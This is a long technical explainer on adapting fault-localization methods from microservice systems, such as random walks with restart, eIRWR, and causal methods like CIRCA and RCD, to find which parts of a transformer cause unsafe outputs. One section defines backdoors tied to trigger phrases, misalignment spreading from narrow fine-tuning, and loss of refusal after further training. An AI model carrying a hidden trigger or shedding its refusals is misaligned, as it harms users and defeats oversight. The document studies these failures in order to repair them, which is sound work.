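# Locating the origin of unsafe behaviour in a neural network with fault-localization methods

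## Microservices, transformers and the question of where a failure starts

Fault localization means finding the part of a system where a failure began. Engineers do this for ordinary programs and, since about the mid-2010s, for web applications made of many small programs working together. When a language model gives a harmful answer, such as usable instructions for making a poison, its developers likewise want to know which part of the neural network caused it. It might be one layer, or a handful of smaller units inside several layers. If they knew, they could try to repair that part and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

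Failures are hard to locate in microservices and transformers for much the same reason. The parts depend on one another, so a disturbance in one shows up in many others, and the part that looks worst need not be the part that went wrong. Operators of web applications have many methods for dealing with this. *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reviews 98 papers on the subject, going back to 2003. How many of these methods could carry over to a neural network depends on how closely the two kinds of system resemble each other.

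### A web shop made of services

A microservice system is an application made up of many small programs, called services, that run separately and send each other requests over a network. Google's *Online Boutique*, a demonstration shop that researchers often use as a test bed, has about ten services. The front end serves the web pages. Other services store the shopping cart, list the products, convert currencies, recommend further items, charge the credit card and estimate shipping costs. When a customer places an order, the front end sends a request to the checkout service, which fetches the cart and then arranges payment, shipping and a confirmation email.

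Each of these requests is a call, and the call graph maps which services send requests to which. An engineer can draw the graph for ten services on a sheet of paper, but industrial systems can be far larger. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which has more than 200,000 microservices. In extreme cases, a single failure there can involve over 10,000 of them.

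Operators monitor microservices through metrics and traces. A metric is a number that monitoring software samples at regular intervals, such as a service's error rate, processor use or latency (the time it takes to respond). A trace follows one request through the application and records when each operation started and ended, and which operation triggered it. Traces are therefore well suited to building the call graph, but they require extra code inside each service. Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, points out that real deployments commonly contain services without that code, so the graph often has gaps.

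Suppose the payment service becomes slow. The checkout service has to wait for it, the front end has to wait for the checkout service, and the customer sees a page that does not load. The operator sees three services with abnormal latency, although only the payment service is faulty. The checkout service and the front end are victims, services that look abnormal only because of a fault elsewhere.

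Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs*, produced this effect on purpose. They ran several copies of each Online Boutique service and added network delay to one copy of the recommendation service. Both copies of the front end, which call the recommendation service, slowed down. The product catalogue, which the recommendation service calls, kept its normal latency. Slowdowns like this spread from the service that answers a request to the service that sent it, and many ranking algorithms rely on that pattern to trace a failure back towards its source.

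However, it does not always hold. In a second experiment, the same researchers put the currency, recommendation and catalogue services on one machine with limited resources and overloaded the currency service. The other two also slowed down, although neither exchanges calls with it, because they were competing for the same processor. In a third experiment, the researchers shut down one copy of the recommendation service. Its requests went to the two remaining copies, whose latency rose. An operator who looked for the slowest service would have suspected those two copies.

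For this reason, some methods use a causal graph, in which an arrow means that a change in one quantity changes another, even if the services exchange no requests. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, note that such a graph can connect services that never communicate but share a virtual machine. Traces record calls directly, but someone has to work out the arrows in a causal graph from expert knowledge or data.

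The size of the unit being measured also matters. Jiang and colleagues describe a service with two entry points, one handling 680,000 requests a second and the other 1,600. When the smaller one's success rate fell to 10%, the whole service's success rate stayed above 99%, so anyone watching only the service-level metric would have missed the failure.

### Fault, failure and root cause

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Many errors never become visible from outside the system. A fault can also be dormant, which means it causes no error until something activates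 it.

A simpler version is enough for most purposes. The fault is the defect or change that causes trouble, the failure is the visible wrong behaviour, and the root cause is the place where the fault sits. In the shop, the fault might be an overload in the payment service and the failure is the page that does not load. The root cause is the payment service. (Usage is not uniform: Pham uses "root cause" for the fault itself.)

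The word "adjudged" matters because someone has to decide where to stop tracing causes. The payment service may be overloaded because of a bad software update, and the update may have gone out because nobody tested it under load. Operators usually stop at something they can restart, enlarge or roll back, which is why Zhang and colleagues can state the task as ranking the services, their running copies or the parts inside them so that the source of the failure comes first. For a trained network, the stopping point is less obvious, and "origin" can mean several things.

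Operators also need to know what normal operation looks like. Pham describes how an anomaly detector builds a baseline from a period of ordinary operation and then flags data that deviate far enough from it. The equivalent for a neural network is a reference run, meaning the normal run, input or model that researchers compare with the abnormal one.

### What a transformer computes

The transformer is the type of neural network behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a score to every small piece of text that could come next.

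The pieces are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list that may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers.

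A standard layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between tokens. Given the text "The Colosseum is in the city of", a head can copy information from the position of "Colosseum" to the position of the last word, where the model has to predict "Rome". The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately, and researchers often associate it with the recall of facts. It contains the neurons, typically about four times as many as the vector has entries. In this report, a component is any part of the network that researchers can examine separately, whether a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron. Each component's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

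Components do not send each other messages in the way that services do. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the arrangement as a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position the model keeps a running sum. Every component reads the sum as it stands, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ in a form that amounts to

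$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the token vectors at the start, $a_k$ for the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ for the output of that layer's MLP block. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that most models apply before each read.) The combined head output $a_k$ is itself a sum with one term per head. This makes it possible to ask, for a given input, exactly how much each component contributed to the stream.

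This design affects the search for a fault in two ways. First, whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component removes it, so a component near the end of the network can read what one near the beginning wrote, without anything in between having changed it. Second, the contributions of different neurons have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

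After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Normalization turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

Within one forward pass, the computation is a known graph without loops. A component can read only what earlier components have written, and an attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. The architecture fixes these routes, whatever the input, so someone studying a transformer does not have to reconstruct them from traces, as the operator of a web shop built from microservices may have to. Later layers can influence earlier ones only between passes, when a generated token becomes input to the next pass. A harmful sentence may therefore stem from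 a word the model chose some way before the harm became visible.

A complete wiring diagram also shows only where information could flow, not which routes matter for a particular answer or what any component is for. Unlike a payment service, which handles payments, a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues describe.

### How the two systems correspond

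Some transformer modules resemble the victims in the web shop. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a module may appear critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, even when its own weights do not contain the capability in question. They compare a model that has had further training with its base model, which serves as the reference. Other studies keep the model fixed and use a harmless version of the prompt as the reference. With either kind of reference, researchers can intervene as well as observe, by swapping a component's output between the two runs, which is called activation patching.

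The table below pairs the main terms. "Close" means the two items play the same role and an engineer could treat them in much the same way. "Loose" means they are similar but differ in a way that could change the result of a root-cause search.

| In a microservice system | In a transformer | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Component (layer, attention head, MLP block or neuron) | Close as a unit that can be isolated, loose as a unit with one job |
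| Call from one service to another | Read from or write to the residual stream | Loose |
| Call graph | Graph of the computation | Close |
| Trace of one request | Record of every component's output in one run | Close |
| Latency spike | Unusual activation (a component output far from its normal value) | Loose |
| Normal period | Reference run | Close |
| Outage | Harmful output | Loose |

### Which failures count as unsafe behaviour

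The harmful behaviours at issue are backdoors, misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning, and loss of refusal. A backdoor is a response that someone has built into a model and tied to a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a dormant fault, and tests without the trigger will not reveal it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In the second behaviour, a model is fine-tuned on examples from one narrow subject, such as computer code with security holes, and then gives harmful answers on other subjects. Loss of refusal means that a model that used to decline dangerous requests now complies with them, typically because further training or direct editing has changed its weights.

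A behaviour such as refusal may not have a single location in the network. Researchers have identified a direction in the residual stream (a particular pattern of numbers) that makes a model refuse when they add it and comply when they remove it. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one, because a model may encode refusal across many layers and components, and other equally important structures may remain undiscovered.

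Implementation bugs and hardware errors make the computation depart from what the designers specified. For example, a programmer may write the attention step so that positions can read later tokens, or a faulty chip may return wrong numbers. The model's output may then be nonsensical or harmful. A backdoor is different because it is in the weights, so the model can produce a harmful answer even when every multiplication is correct.

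Most failures that service operators handle are closer to bugs. Zhang and colleagues' catalogue includes memory leaks, disk errors, badly written database queries and network congestion. Avižienis and colleagues also recognize failures in which a system meets its specification but the specification doesn't adequately describe the system's purpose. Harmful answers from a correctly running model fit this category better, with the added difficulty that nobody has written a specification for an individual attention head.

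A developer can often tell whether a harmful answer comes from the weights or from a faulty chip or programming error. The test is to run the same weights on the same input with different hardware and independently written software, holding fixed any randomness in the choice of tokens. The harmful answer should recur only if it comes from the weights.

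## Ranking services by how anomalies spread

An operator looking for the service behind a slow checkout page can start from anomaly scores, which measure how far each service is from its normal state, for example how much its latency has risen above the usual level. The simplest method is to sort the services by score and inspect the top one. This works if the faulty service has the highest score, but a service affected by the fault can score higher.

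### Why the highest score can mislead

Khan and Farea (2026), in *eIRWR*, give the example of a caller that retries slow requests. Suppose the payment service starts taking two seconds to answer instead of a tenth of a second. The checkout service makes three attempts, waiting one second each time, and then reports an error. The payment service shows a longer response time and perhaps nothing else. The checkout service shows a three-second delay and a burst of errors, so it may get the higher score although nothing is wrong with it.

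The survey *Anomaly Detection and Failure Root Cause Analysis in (Micro)Service-Based Cloud Applications* (Soldani and Brogi, 2021) describes two methods, CauseInfer and Microscope, that trace anomalies through the dependencies between services. Both start at the front end and move from each anomalous service to the anomalous services it depends on. When they reach an anomalous service whose dependencies all look normal, they list it as a possible root cause. Two other methods in the survey, PAL and FChain, sort the anomalous services by when their anomalies began, because the earliest anomaly is the most likely to have spread to the rest.

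All four methods must classify each service as anomalous or not, and one wrong classification can end the search in the wrong place. A random walk can use the anomaly scores directly, without a cut-off.

### The random walk with restart

A random walk with restart ranks services by how often an imaginary walker visits them. It works as follows:

1. Divide the anomaly scores by their total, so that they add up to one. Place the walker on a service drawn at random with these probabilities.
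2. With probability $\alpha$, the restart rate, move the walker to a service drawn afresh from the same probabilities.
3. Otherwise, move the walker along one of the edges that leave its current service. Busier edges, such as those that carry more calls, get a higher probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and rank the services by the share of time the walker spent at each.

Software rarely needs to simulate the walker, because the long-run shares satisfy an equation. Let $s_j$ be the anomaly score of service $j$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that a walker at service $i$ who doesn't restart goes to $j$. The share of time $r_j$ spent at $j$ is then

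$$r_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha) \sum_i r_i P_{ij}$$

A program can start with $r = s$ and apply this formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

The restart rate $\alpha$ controls how much the ranking depends on the anomaly scores and how much on the graph. At $\alpha = 1$ the walker never follows an edge, so the services are ranked by anomaly score alone. Near $\alpha = 0$ the ranking depends almost entirely on the shape of the graph.

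The formula comes from PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links that lead to them. In ordinary PageRank the jumps are equally likely to land on any page, but in personalized PageRank they go to chosen pages, which correspond here to suspicious services.

### A four-service example

Suppose service A calls B and C, and both of them call D. The anomaly scores are 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D. The walker moves from caller to callee, and A splits its calls evenly between B and C. Since D calls nothing, it gets an edge back to itself, called a self-loop. The restart rate is 0.5.

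No edge leads to A, so the walker gets there only by restarting:

$$r_A = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

Services B and C each receive their restart share and half of what leaves A:

$$r_B = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.2125$$

$$r_C = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.1125$$

Everything that leaves B and C goes to D, which also keeps what it already has:

$$r_D = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times (0.2125 + 0.1125 + r_D)$$

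The solution is $r_D = 0.625$. D therefore ranks first, although B has the highest anomaly score.

However, this example makes the method look better than it is. Rearranging the last equation gives $r_D = s_D + r_B + r_C$, so D can never rank below B or C. Suppose the fault is in B, and the scores are 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.1 for D. The walk still ranks D first, with 0.475 against 0.2875 for B.

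The self-loop causes the error. If the walker always restarts after visiting D, both rankings are correct. The original scores then give D 0.45 and B 0.31, and the scores for a fault in B give B 0.38 and D 0.31. A self-loop is useful only if its strength depends on the evidence that the service is at fault.

### Which way the walker moves

Slowness usually spreads from callee to caller, so the walker in the example moves from caller to callee to trace it back towards its source.

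Papers use easily confused conventions for the direction of edges. In some graphs in Soldani and Brogi's survey, an arrow from X to Y means that trouble in X can cause trouble in Y, so following the arrows leads away from the cause. In others, it means that X depends on Y, so following the arrows leads towards the cause. *CausalRCA* (2022) reverses every edge of its causal graph before running PageRank. It also uses $\alpha$ for the probability of continuing the walk, so its default of 0.85 corresponds to a restart rate of 0.15.

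In the version of personalized PageRank that Khan and Farea use for comparison, scores flow the other way. Each service collects the scores of the services it calls:

$$r_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha) \sum_j w_{ij} r_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the share of service $i$'s calls that go to $j$. The change looks small, but it reverses the result in the four-service example (with no self-loop at D, since D makes no calls):

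| Service | Anomaly score | Walker goes from caller to callee | Each service collects its callees' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2125 | 0.275 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1125 | 0.175 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.15 |

In the last column D comes last. B and C add D's score to their own, while D has nothing to collect.

### What the main methods change

MonitorRank (2013) uses correlation to guide the walker. In Soldani and Brogi's account, the walker starts at the front end and takes a fixed number of steps. At each step it can stay where it is, move to a service that the current one calls, or move to one that calls the current one. The more closely a service's metrics rise and fall with those of the front end, the more likely the walker is to go there. The service with the most visits ranks first.

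*CloudRanger* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) also lets the walker stay or move in either direction, but it doesn't need a call graph. It infers from monitoring data which services affect which, and runs the walk on the resulting graph. The walk is second-order, which normally means that the next step depends on the previous service as well as the current one. In a simulation and on IBM's Bluemix cloud platform, CloudRanger was 10% more accurate than some of the leading earlier methods.

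MicroRCA adds the machines to the graph and connects each service to the machine that hosts it, so the search can also reach services whose only link is a shared machine. The method then extracts the part of the graph around the anomalous services and runs an adapted version of MonitorRank's walk on it. *MicroRCA* reports 89% precision on faults injected into a benchmark application.

*MicroHECL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a method built for Alibaba's e-commerce system, which has more than 30,000 services. Instead of using a random walk, the method starts at the service where someone noticed the problem and looks for anomalous neighbours in a direction that depends on the type of anomaly. Slow responses and errors spread from callee to caller, so it traces them from caller to callee. Abnormal traffic spreads from caller to callee, so it traces that from callee to caller.

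Each chain grows until it reaches no further anomalous services, and the services at the ends become candidates for the root cause. MicroHECL drops a call from a chain if its metric doesn't move with the neighbouring call's metric. In the tests, this pruning cut the average search from 75 to 46 seconds, and the root cause was among the top three candidates just as often. The method then ranks the candidates by how closely their metrics follow the business figure that triggered the search, such as the number of completed orders.

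Liu and colleagues tested MicroHECL on 75 real incidents for which engineers had recorded the root cause. One of their measures was mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the true root cause in each incident's ranked list, so an incident counts as 1 if the root cause comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. MicroHECL scored 0.58, compared with 0.44 for Microscope and 0.37 for MonitorRank. It ranked the root cause first in 48% of the incidents.

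One weakness of the comparison is that Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two competing methods from published descriptions. They attribute MonitorRank's lower score to its reliance on correlation with the front end. This correlation fades as an anomaly spreads, so MonitorRank favours services close to the front end.

MicroHECL was also in daily use. Over more than five months it handled over 600 incidents, and the root cause was among its top three candidates 68% of the time. Its failures included anomalies that built up slowly, starting before the one-hour window it examines, and incidents in which no service's metrics looked abnormal.

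Methods can also change where the walker restarts. *MicroRank* (2021) combines PageRank with counts of the failed and successful requests that passed through each service. According to Khan and Farea, these counts weight the restarts. *Online Multi-modal Root Cause Identification in Microservice Systems* (2024) restarts the walker only at the node that represents the system-level symptom, so the anomaly scores of individual services do not affect the restart.

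### eIRWR and the value of a better restart

Khan and Farea published Enhanced Iterative Random Walk with Restart (eIRWR) in August 2026. It needs only a call graph and one anomaly score per service. They also examine why some earlier random-walk methods did better than others.

Khan and Farea took three call graphs, with 11,966, 17,379 and 24,368 services, from traces that Alibaba had released from a production cluster. The traces don't record which service was at fault in any real incident, so they simulated incidents. For each one, they picked a random service that other services call, made it the root cause and gave it a fault signal of 1. Each caller received 0.6 times the signal of the service it called, multiplied by the share of its calls that went to that service. The signal spread for up to five steps, and they then added random noise to every service's score.

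Khan and Farea set the root cause's own anomaly score separately and call it visibility. At a visibility of 0, the root cause usually shows only noise, although in some incidents part of the signal returns to it through loops in the call graph. A direct caller that sends all its requests to the root cause gets a score of about 0.6. At a visibility of 0.3, a caller that sends more than half its requests there will typically score higher than the root cause. At 0.5, the share has to exceed about five sixths. They ran 200 incidents on each graph at each of seven visibility levels.

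One of their incidents has the same structure as the four-service example: A calls B and C, and both call D, the root cause. B sends 62% of its calls to D. At a visibility of 0.3, B had the highest anomaly score of all 11,966 services, and D's score was 82% of B's. Personalized PageRank ranked D 86th. In this version, each service collects the scores of the services it calls, so B and C gained from D's score. D calls no other service, so it had only its restart share.

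A basic variant of the walk ranked D 15th. It includes "resilience damping", which is meant to represent services that stop a failure from spreading, for example by returning a stored answer when a request times out. If each service stops a fraction $R$ of failures, the walk multiplies every transition by $1-R$.

Khan and Farea proved that uniform damping is equivalent to a higher restart rate. In personalized PageRank, each step passes on a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the score. With damping it passes on $(1-\alpha)(1-R)$. Undamped PageRank gives the same ranking if its restart rate $\alpha'$ satisfies

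$$1-\alpha' = (1-\alpha)(1-R), \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha' = \alpha + R - \alpha R$$

The two sets of scores then differ only by a constant factor. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $R = 0.1$, the equivalent restart rate is 0.235. On the smallest graph, damped PageRank and undamped PageRank with this restart rate had the same mean reciprocal rank to two decimals at all three visibility levels. Damping therefore adds no information about how faults spread, and an operator can get the same benefit by changing only the restart rate.

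eIRWR's larger gains come from three other changes. The first is a sharpened restart, which raises the anomaly scores to a power $q$ and rescales them:

$$u_i = \frac{s_i^q}{\sum_j s_j^q}$$

Khan and Farea use $q = 2$ when the highest score is at least 20 times the average, no sharpening when it is less than five times the average, and intermediate values in between. With $q = 2$, the scores from the four-service example become 0.03 for A, 0.53 for B, 0.13 for C and 0.30 for D. Sharpening doesn't raise D's score relative to that of B, the highest-scoring service affected by D. It helps in large graphs, where the small scores of thousands of healthy services would otherwise attract many of the restarts.

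eIRWR also adds self-loops, but only to services whose anomaly score, relative to the highest one, exceeds the weight of each of their other edges. Finally, it adds weak backward edges, which let a service collect some of its callers' scores. In the incident above, D could then collect from B and C, which were both strongly anomalous. B's own callers looked almost normal, so B gained little from them. eIRWR put D first and gave B 83% of D's score. The result held in all 200 repetitions with new noise, but Khan and Farea had chosen the incident because a victim had the highest score.

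The following table shows the mean reciprocal rank that Khan and Farea report, averaged over the three graphs.

| Method, as they implemented it | Visibility 0 | Visibility 0.1 | Visibility 0.3 | Visibility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudRanger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MicroHECL | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MicroRCA (personalized PageRank) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MonitorRank | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
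| Walk with resilience damping | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| eIRWR | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

At a visibility of 0.3, eIRWR ranked the root cause first in 65% of incidents and in the top five in 95%. At 0.5, it ranked the root cause first in 91%. At 0.1 or below, every method in the table usually failed. eIRWR improved the root cause's average position at 0.1 from 920th to 316th, which is still too low to be useful to an engineer.

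Khan and Farea also switched off parts of eIRWR on the smallest graph. At a visibility of 0.3, the full method scored 0.79. It scored 0.54 without self-loops, 0.76 without sharpening, 0.87 without backward edges, and 0.11 without any of the three. The backward edges, which determined the result in the illustrative incident, therefore lowered average accuracy at this visibility, although they raised it at 0.1.

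The same experiment tested a walk from caller to callee, the direction used in the four-service example. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.03 or less. The walker drifted to services that make no calls, whether or not they were at fault. This bias, which favoured D in the small example, is a serious defect in a graph with thousands of services.

The older methods' low scores are weak evidence of how well the original systems work. Khan and Farea's version of MicroHECL collects anomaly scores over five steps and ignores a service's own score, so a root cause that calls no other service gets zero. This affected 39% to 46% of the root causes. The original system, which Liu and colleagues ran at Alibaba, treats such a service as a natural end point of a chain. The versions of MicroRCA and CloudRanger in the table also differ from the originals. This MicroRCA has no machines in its graph, and this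 CloudRanger chooses each step from the current service alone.

A more important gap is that Khan and Farea didn't test the plain ranking by anomaly score, which they excluded because it doesn't use the call graph. But raising the restart rate from 0.15 to 0.235 moves personalized PageRank towards that ranking, and on the smallest graph this change raised the mean reciprocal rank at a visibility of 0.5 from 0.18 to 0.66. This suggests that much of what the older walks added to the scores was harmful. Without a comparison to the plain ranking, we can't tell how much of eIRWR's 0.95 comes from the graph.

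The simulation also favours methods that assume anomalies spread from callee to caller. It includes no retries, even though Khan and Farea use retries as their example of how an affected service can look worse than the faulty one. They also tried the methods on three minutes of real response times from the largest graph, but with no record of what was wrong, the data showed no advantage for eIRWR. The evidence for eIRWR comes from simulated incidents, whereas MicroHECL's results come from real ones.

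### What the method assumes

A random walk with restart depends on four assumptions, and anyone who applies it to a neural network takes them on as well.

This ranking method needs a graph that is known and sparse, with each service connected to only a few others. The Alibaba graphs average between two and four outgoing edges per service. If every service instead linked to every other with equal weight, the walker's steps would add nearly the same amount to every service, and the final order would be the order of the anomaly scores. A dense graph can still be informative if its weights are very uneven, but the result then depends on getting the weights right.

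The anomaly scores have to be comparable across services. If the checkout service scores 0.4 and the payment service scores 0.3, the checkout service should be further from normal. If one service's detector is too sensitive, the walker will keep restarting there. Liu and colleagues found it difficult to make scores comparable even for three familiar metrics. Response times rise and fall with the hour and the day of the week, error counts are zero most of the time, and request rates roughly follow a normal distribution, so the team built a separate detector for each metric.

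Ranking services also requires knowing which way an anomaly spreads. Slowness and traffic surges spread in different directions, so a method that treats all anomalies alike will search in the wrong direction for some of them. A plain call graph also has no edges for anomalies that spread between services through a shared machine.

Finally, the basic walk can't represent effects that cancel each other out. Anomaly scores and edge weights are never negative, so before rescaling, a higher score at one service can raise the results for others but can't lower them. In a real system, a fault might slow the catalogue service while a failure elsewhere speeds it up by reducing the number of requests it receives. Its latency may then look normal.

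## Finding the service whose own behaviour changed

A random walk traces a failure by following edges from the services that look abnormal. Other methods check whether each service still responds to its inputs as it did before the failure. If the checkout service is slow only because the payment service is slow, the checkout service's response to its inputs has not changed, so these methods should rule it out however high its latency is.

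### Mechanism change

Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery*, work with a causal graph whose nodes are metrics, such as payment latency. A node's parents are the metrics with arrows pointing to it. A metric $X$ is a root cause if its probability distribution, given its parents $\mathrm{Pa}(X)$, differs between normal operation and the failure:

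$$P_{\text{normal}}(X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X)) \neq P_{\text{failure}}(X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X))$$

A mechanism change alters a metric's distribution conditional on its parents. A metric that only inherits an anomaly also takes unusual values, but its parents' values account for them, so its conditional distribution stays the same.

Ikram and colleagues treat a fault as a soft intervention, which means that the node keeps its incoming arrows but responds to them differently. A hard intervention would fix the node at a chosen value and cut it off from its parents. (A language model that runs the same weights on two prompts undergoes no mechanism change in this sense.)

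Suppose checkout latency is normally payment latency plus the time the checkout service spends on its own work. Payment latency averages 100 ms with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and the checkout service's own work averages 50 ms with a standard deviation of 5 ms. Slowness spreads from the called service to its caller, so payment latency is the parent of checkout latency, even though the checkout service sends the requests.

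The table gives two scores for each service. The plain score is the distance from the service's usual latency, in standard deviations (about 11 ms for checkout). The conditional score is the distance from the latency predicted from its parents. Payment latency has no parents here, so its two scores are equal.

| What happens | Payment latency | Checkout latency | Plain scores | Conditional scores |
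|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service slows down | 300 ms | 350 ms | payment 20, checkout 18 | payment 20, checkout 0 |
| The checkout service slows down | 100 ms | 350 ms | payment 0, checkout 18 | payment 0, checkout 40 |
| The payment service slows down, and a bad update makes the checkout service skip its own work | 150 ms | 150 ms | payment 5, checkout 0 | payment 5, checkout 10 |

In the first case, the plain scores barely separate the two services, while the conditional scores clearly do. In the third case, two faults cancel out in the checkout latency, so a method that measures only how abnormal each service is will miss the bad update. The conditional score detects it because a healthy checkout service would have taken 200 ms.

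### Where the causal graph comes from

The conditional score is only as accurate as the list of parents. If the graph has no arrow from payment latency to checkout latency, the checkout service is compared only with its own past and again appears to be at fault.

CIRCA, a method from 2022, builds the graph from operators' knowledge. Operators sort the metrics into categories such as traffic and latency, and CIRCA combines these with the call graph and a set of rules about which category affects which. Under one rule, the traffic reaching a callee affects its caller's latency. Ikram and colleagues object that this is true only if the caller waits for a response. When a service sends a request and continues with other work, the rule adds a false arrow to the graph.

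Other methods learn the graph from monitoring data, which is called causal discovery. The most common choice is the PC algorithm. It starts with an edge between every pair of metrics and removes an edge if the two metrics are statistically independent, either on their own or when some other metrics are held fixed. Suppose payment latency affects front-end latency only through checkout latency. Among requests with the same checkout latency, payment latency gives no further information about front-end latency, so the algorithm removes the edge between them.

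The algorithm then tries to orient the remaining edges, which is harder. The chain from payment through checkout to front end would produce the same pattern of independence if both arrows pointed the other way. The algorithm can infer direction from the data only in certain arrangements, such as when two unrelated causes have a common effect. The PC algorithm also assumes that no unmeasured quantity influences two of the metrics. This assumption is false when services share an unmonitored machine.

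Granger tests use time instead. One metric "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve the prediction of the other's future values. This works poorly when a slowdown spreads in milliseconds and the monitoring software samples once a minute, because cause and effect then appear in the same sample. Gradient-based methods give every possible edge a weight and adjust all the weights together until the graph fits the data, with a penalty for loops. CausalRCA learns its graph this way before running PageRank.

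Pham and colleagues tested nine causal discovery methods on simulated data for which they knew the true graph. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are real with the share of real edges that the method finds, and reaches 1 for a perfect graph. No method scored above 0.54 on any dataset. On one pair of datasets, the PC algorithm scored 0.49 with 10 nodes and 0.38 with 50. When edge directions didn't count, the same graphs scored 0.65 and 0.47, so wrong directions explain only part of the error. Going from 10 to 50 nodes also made the methods between seven and several thousand times slower.

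### CIRCA's regression test

Once it has a graph, CIRCA tests each metric as follows:

1. Use data from before the failure to fit a regression that predicts the metric from its parents.
2. Measure how far the predictions usually miss, as a standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Apply the same regression to the data from the failure, and divide each miss by $\sigma$.
4. Rank the metrics by their largest result.

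If $x_t$ is the metric at time $t$, $\mathrm{pa}_t$ are the values of its parents and $f$ is the fitted regression, the score is

$$\max_t \frac{|x_t - f(\mathrm{pa}_t)|}{\sigma}$$

In the checkout example, $f$ adds 50 ms to the payment latency and $\sigma$ is 5 ms, which gives the conditional scores in the table.

However, payment latency normally stays near 100 ms, so the regression has no data on how a healthy checkout service behaves when payment latency reaches 300 ms and has to extrapolate. Ikram and colleagues point out that latency can grow steadily with load until the processor is saturated and then rise sharply. A straight line fitted to data from quiet hours would predict too little latency for a healthy service under heavy load, and CIRCA would then wrongly report a mechanism change.

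### RCD's divide-and-conquer search

RCD (Root Cause Discovery), by Ikram and colleagues, makes no assumption about the shape of the relationships between metrics and avoids learning the whole causal graph. It relies mainly on an extra variable, the F-node, which is 0 for every sample from normal operation and 1 for every sample from the failure. A metric whose mechanism is unchanged becomes independent of the F-node once its parents are held fixed. A root cause stays dependent on the F-node no matter which other metrics are held fixed.

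Testing every metric against every possible set of others would take too long, so RCD works in rounds:

1. Combine the normal and faulty data and add the F-node.
2. Split the metrics at random into small subsets.
3. Within each subset, drop every metric that is independent of the F-node, either on its own or once other metrics in the subset are held fixed.
4. Pool the metrics that remain, split them again, and repeat until no more than a preset number are left.

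Suppose payment latency and checkout latency start in different subsets. Nothing else in checkout latency's subset explains its rise, so RCD mistakenly keeps it after the first round. In a later round, the two latencies are in the same subset. Among samples with the same payment latency, checkout latency no longer helps distinguish samples taken before the failure from those taken during it, so RCD drops checkout latency.

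Ikram and colleagues prove that this procedure returns the true root causes if the independence tests make no errors, there are no hidden common causes, and a technical condition holds that rules out exact cancellations. On real data, the tests do make errors, and they also need overlapping values from before and during the failure. If payment latency never takes the same value in both periods, RCD has no matching samples to use as evidence, whereas CIRCA extrapolates.

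A successor, BRCD, returns to using a graph, but one that is only partly directed. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu learn the graph before the failure, when data are plentiful, and leave an edge undirected if its direction can't be determined from the data.

### Ranking without a graph

Several methods score each metric only against its own past, without using its parents. NSigma uses the plain score from the table, which subtracts the metric's normal average from its value and divides the result by its normal standard deviation. Pham explains that the underlying rule assumes normal values follow a bell curve, so a value more than, say, three standard deviations above the average counts as an anomaly.

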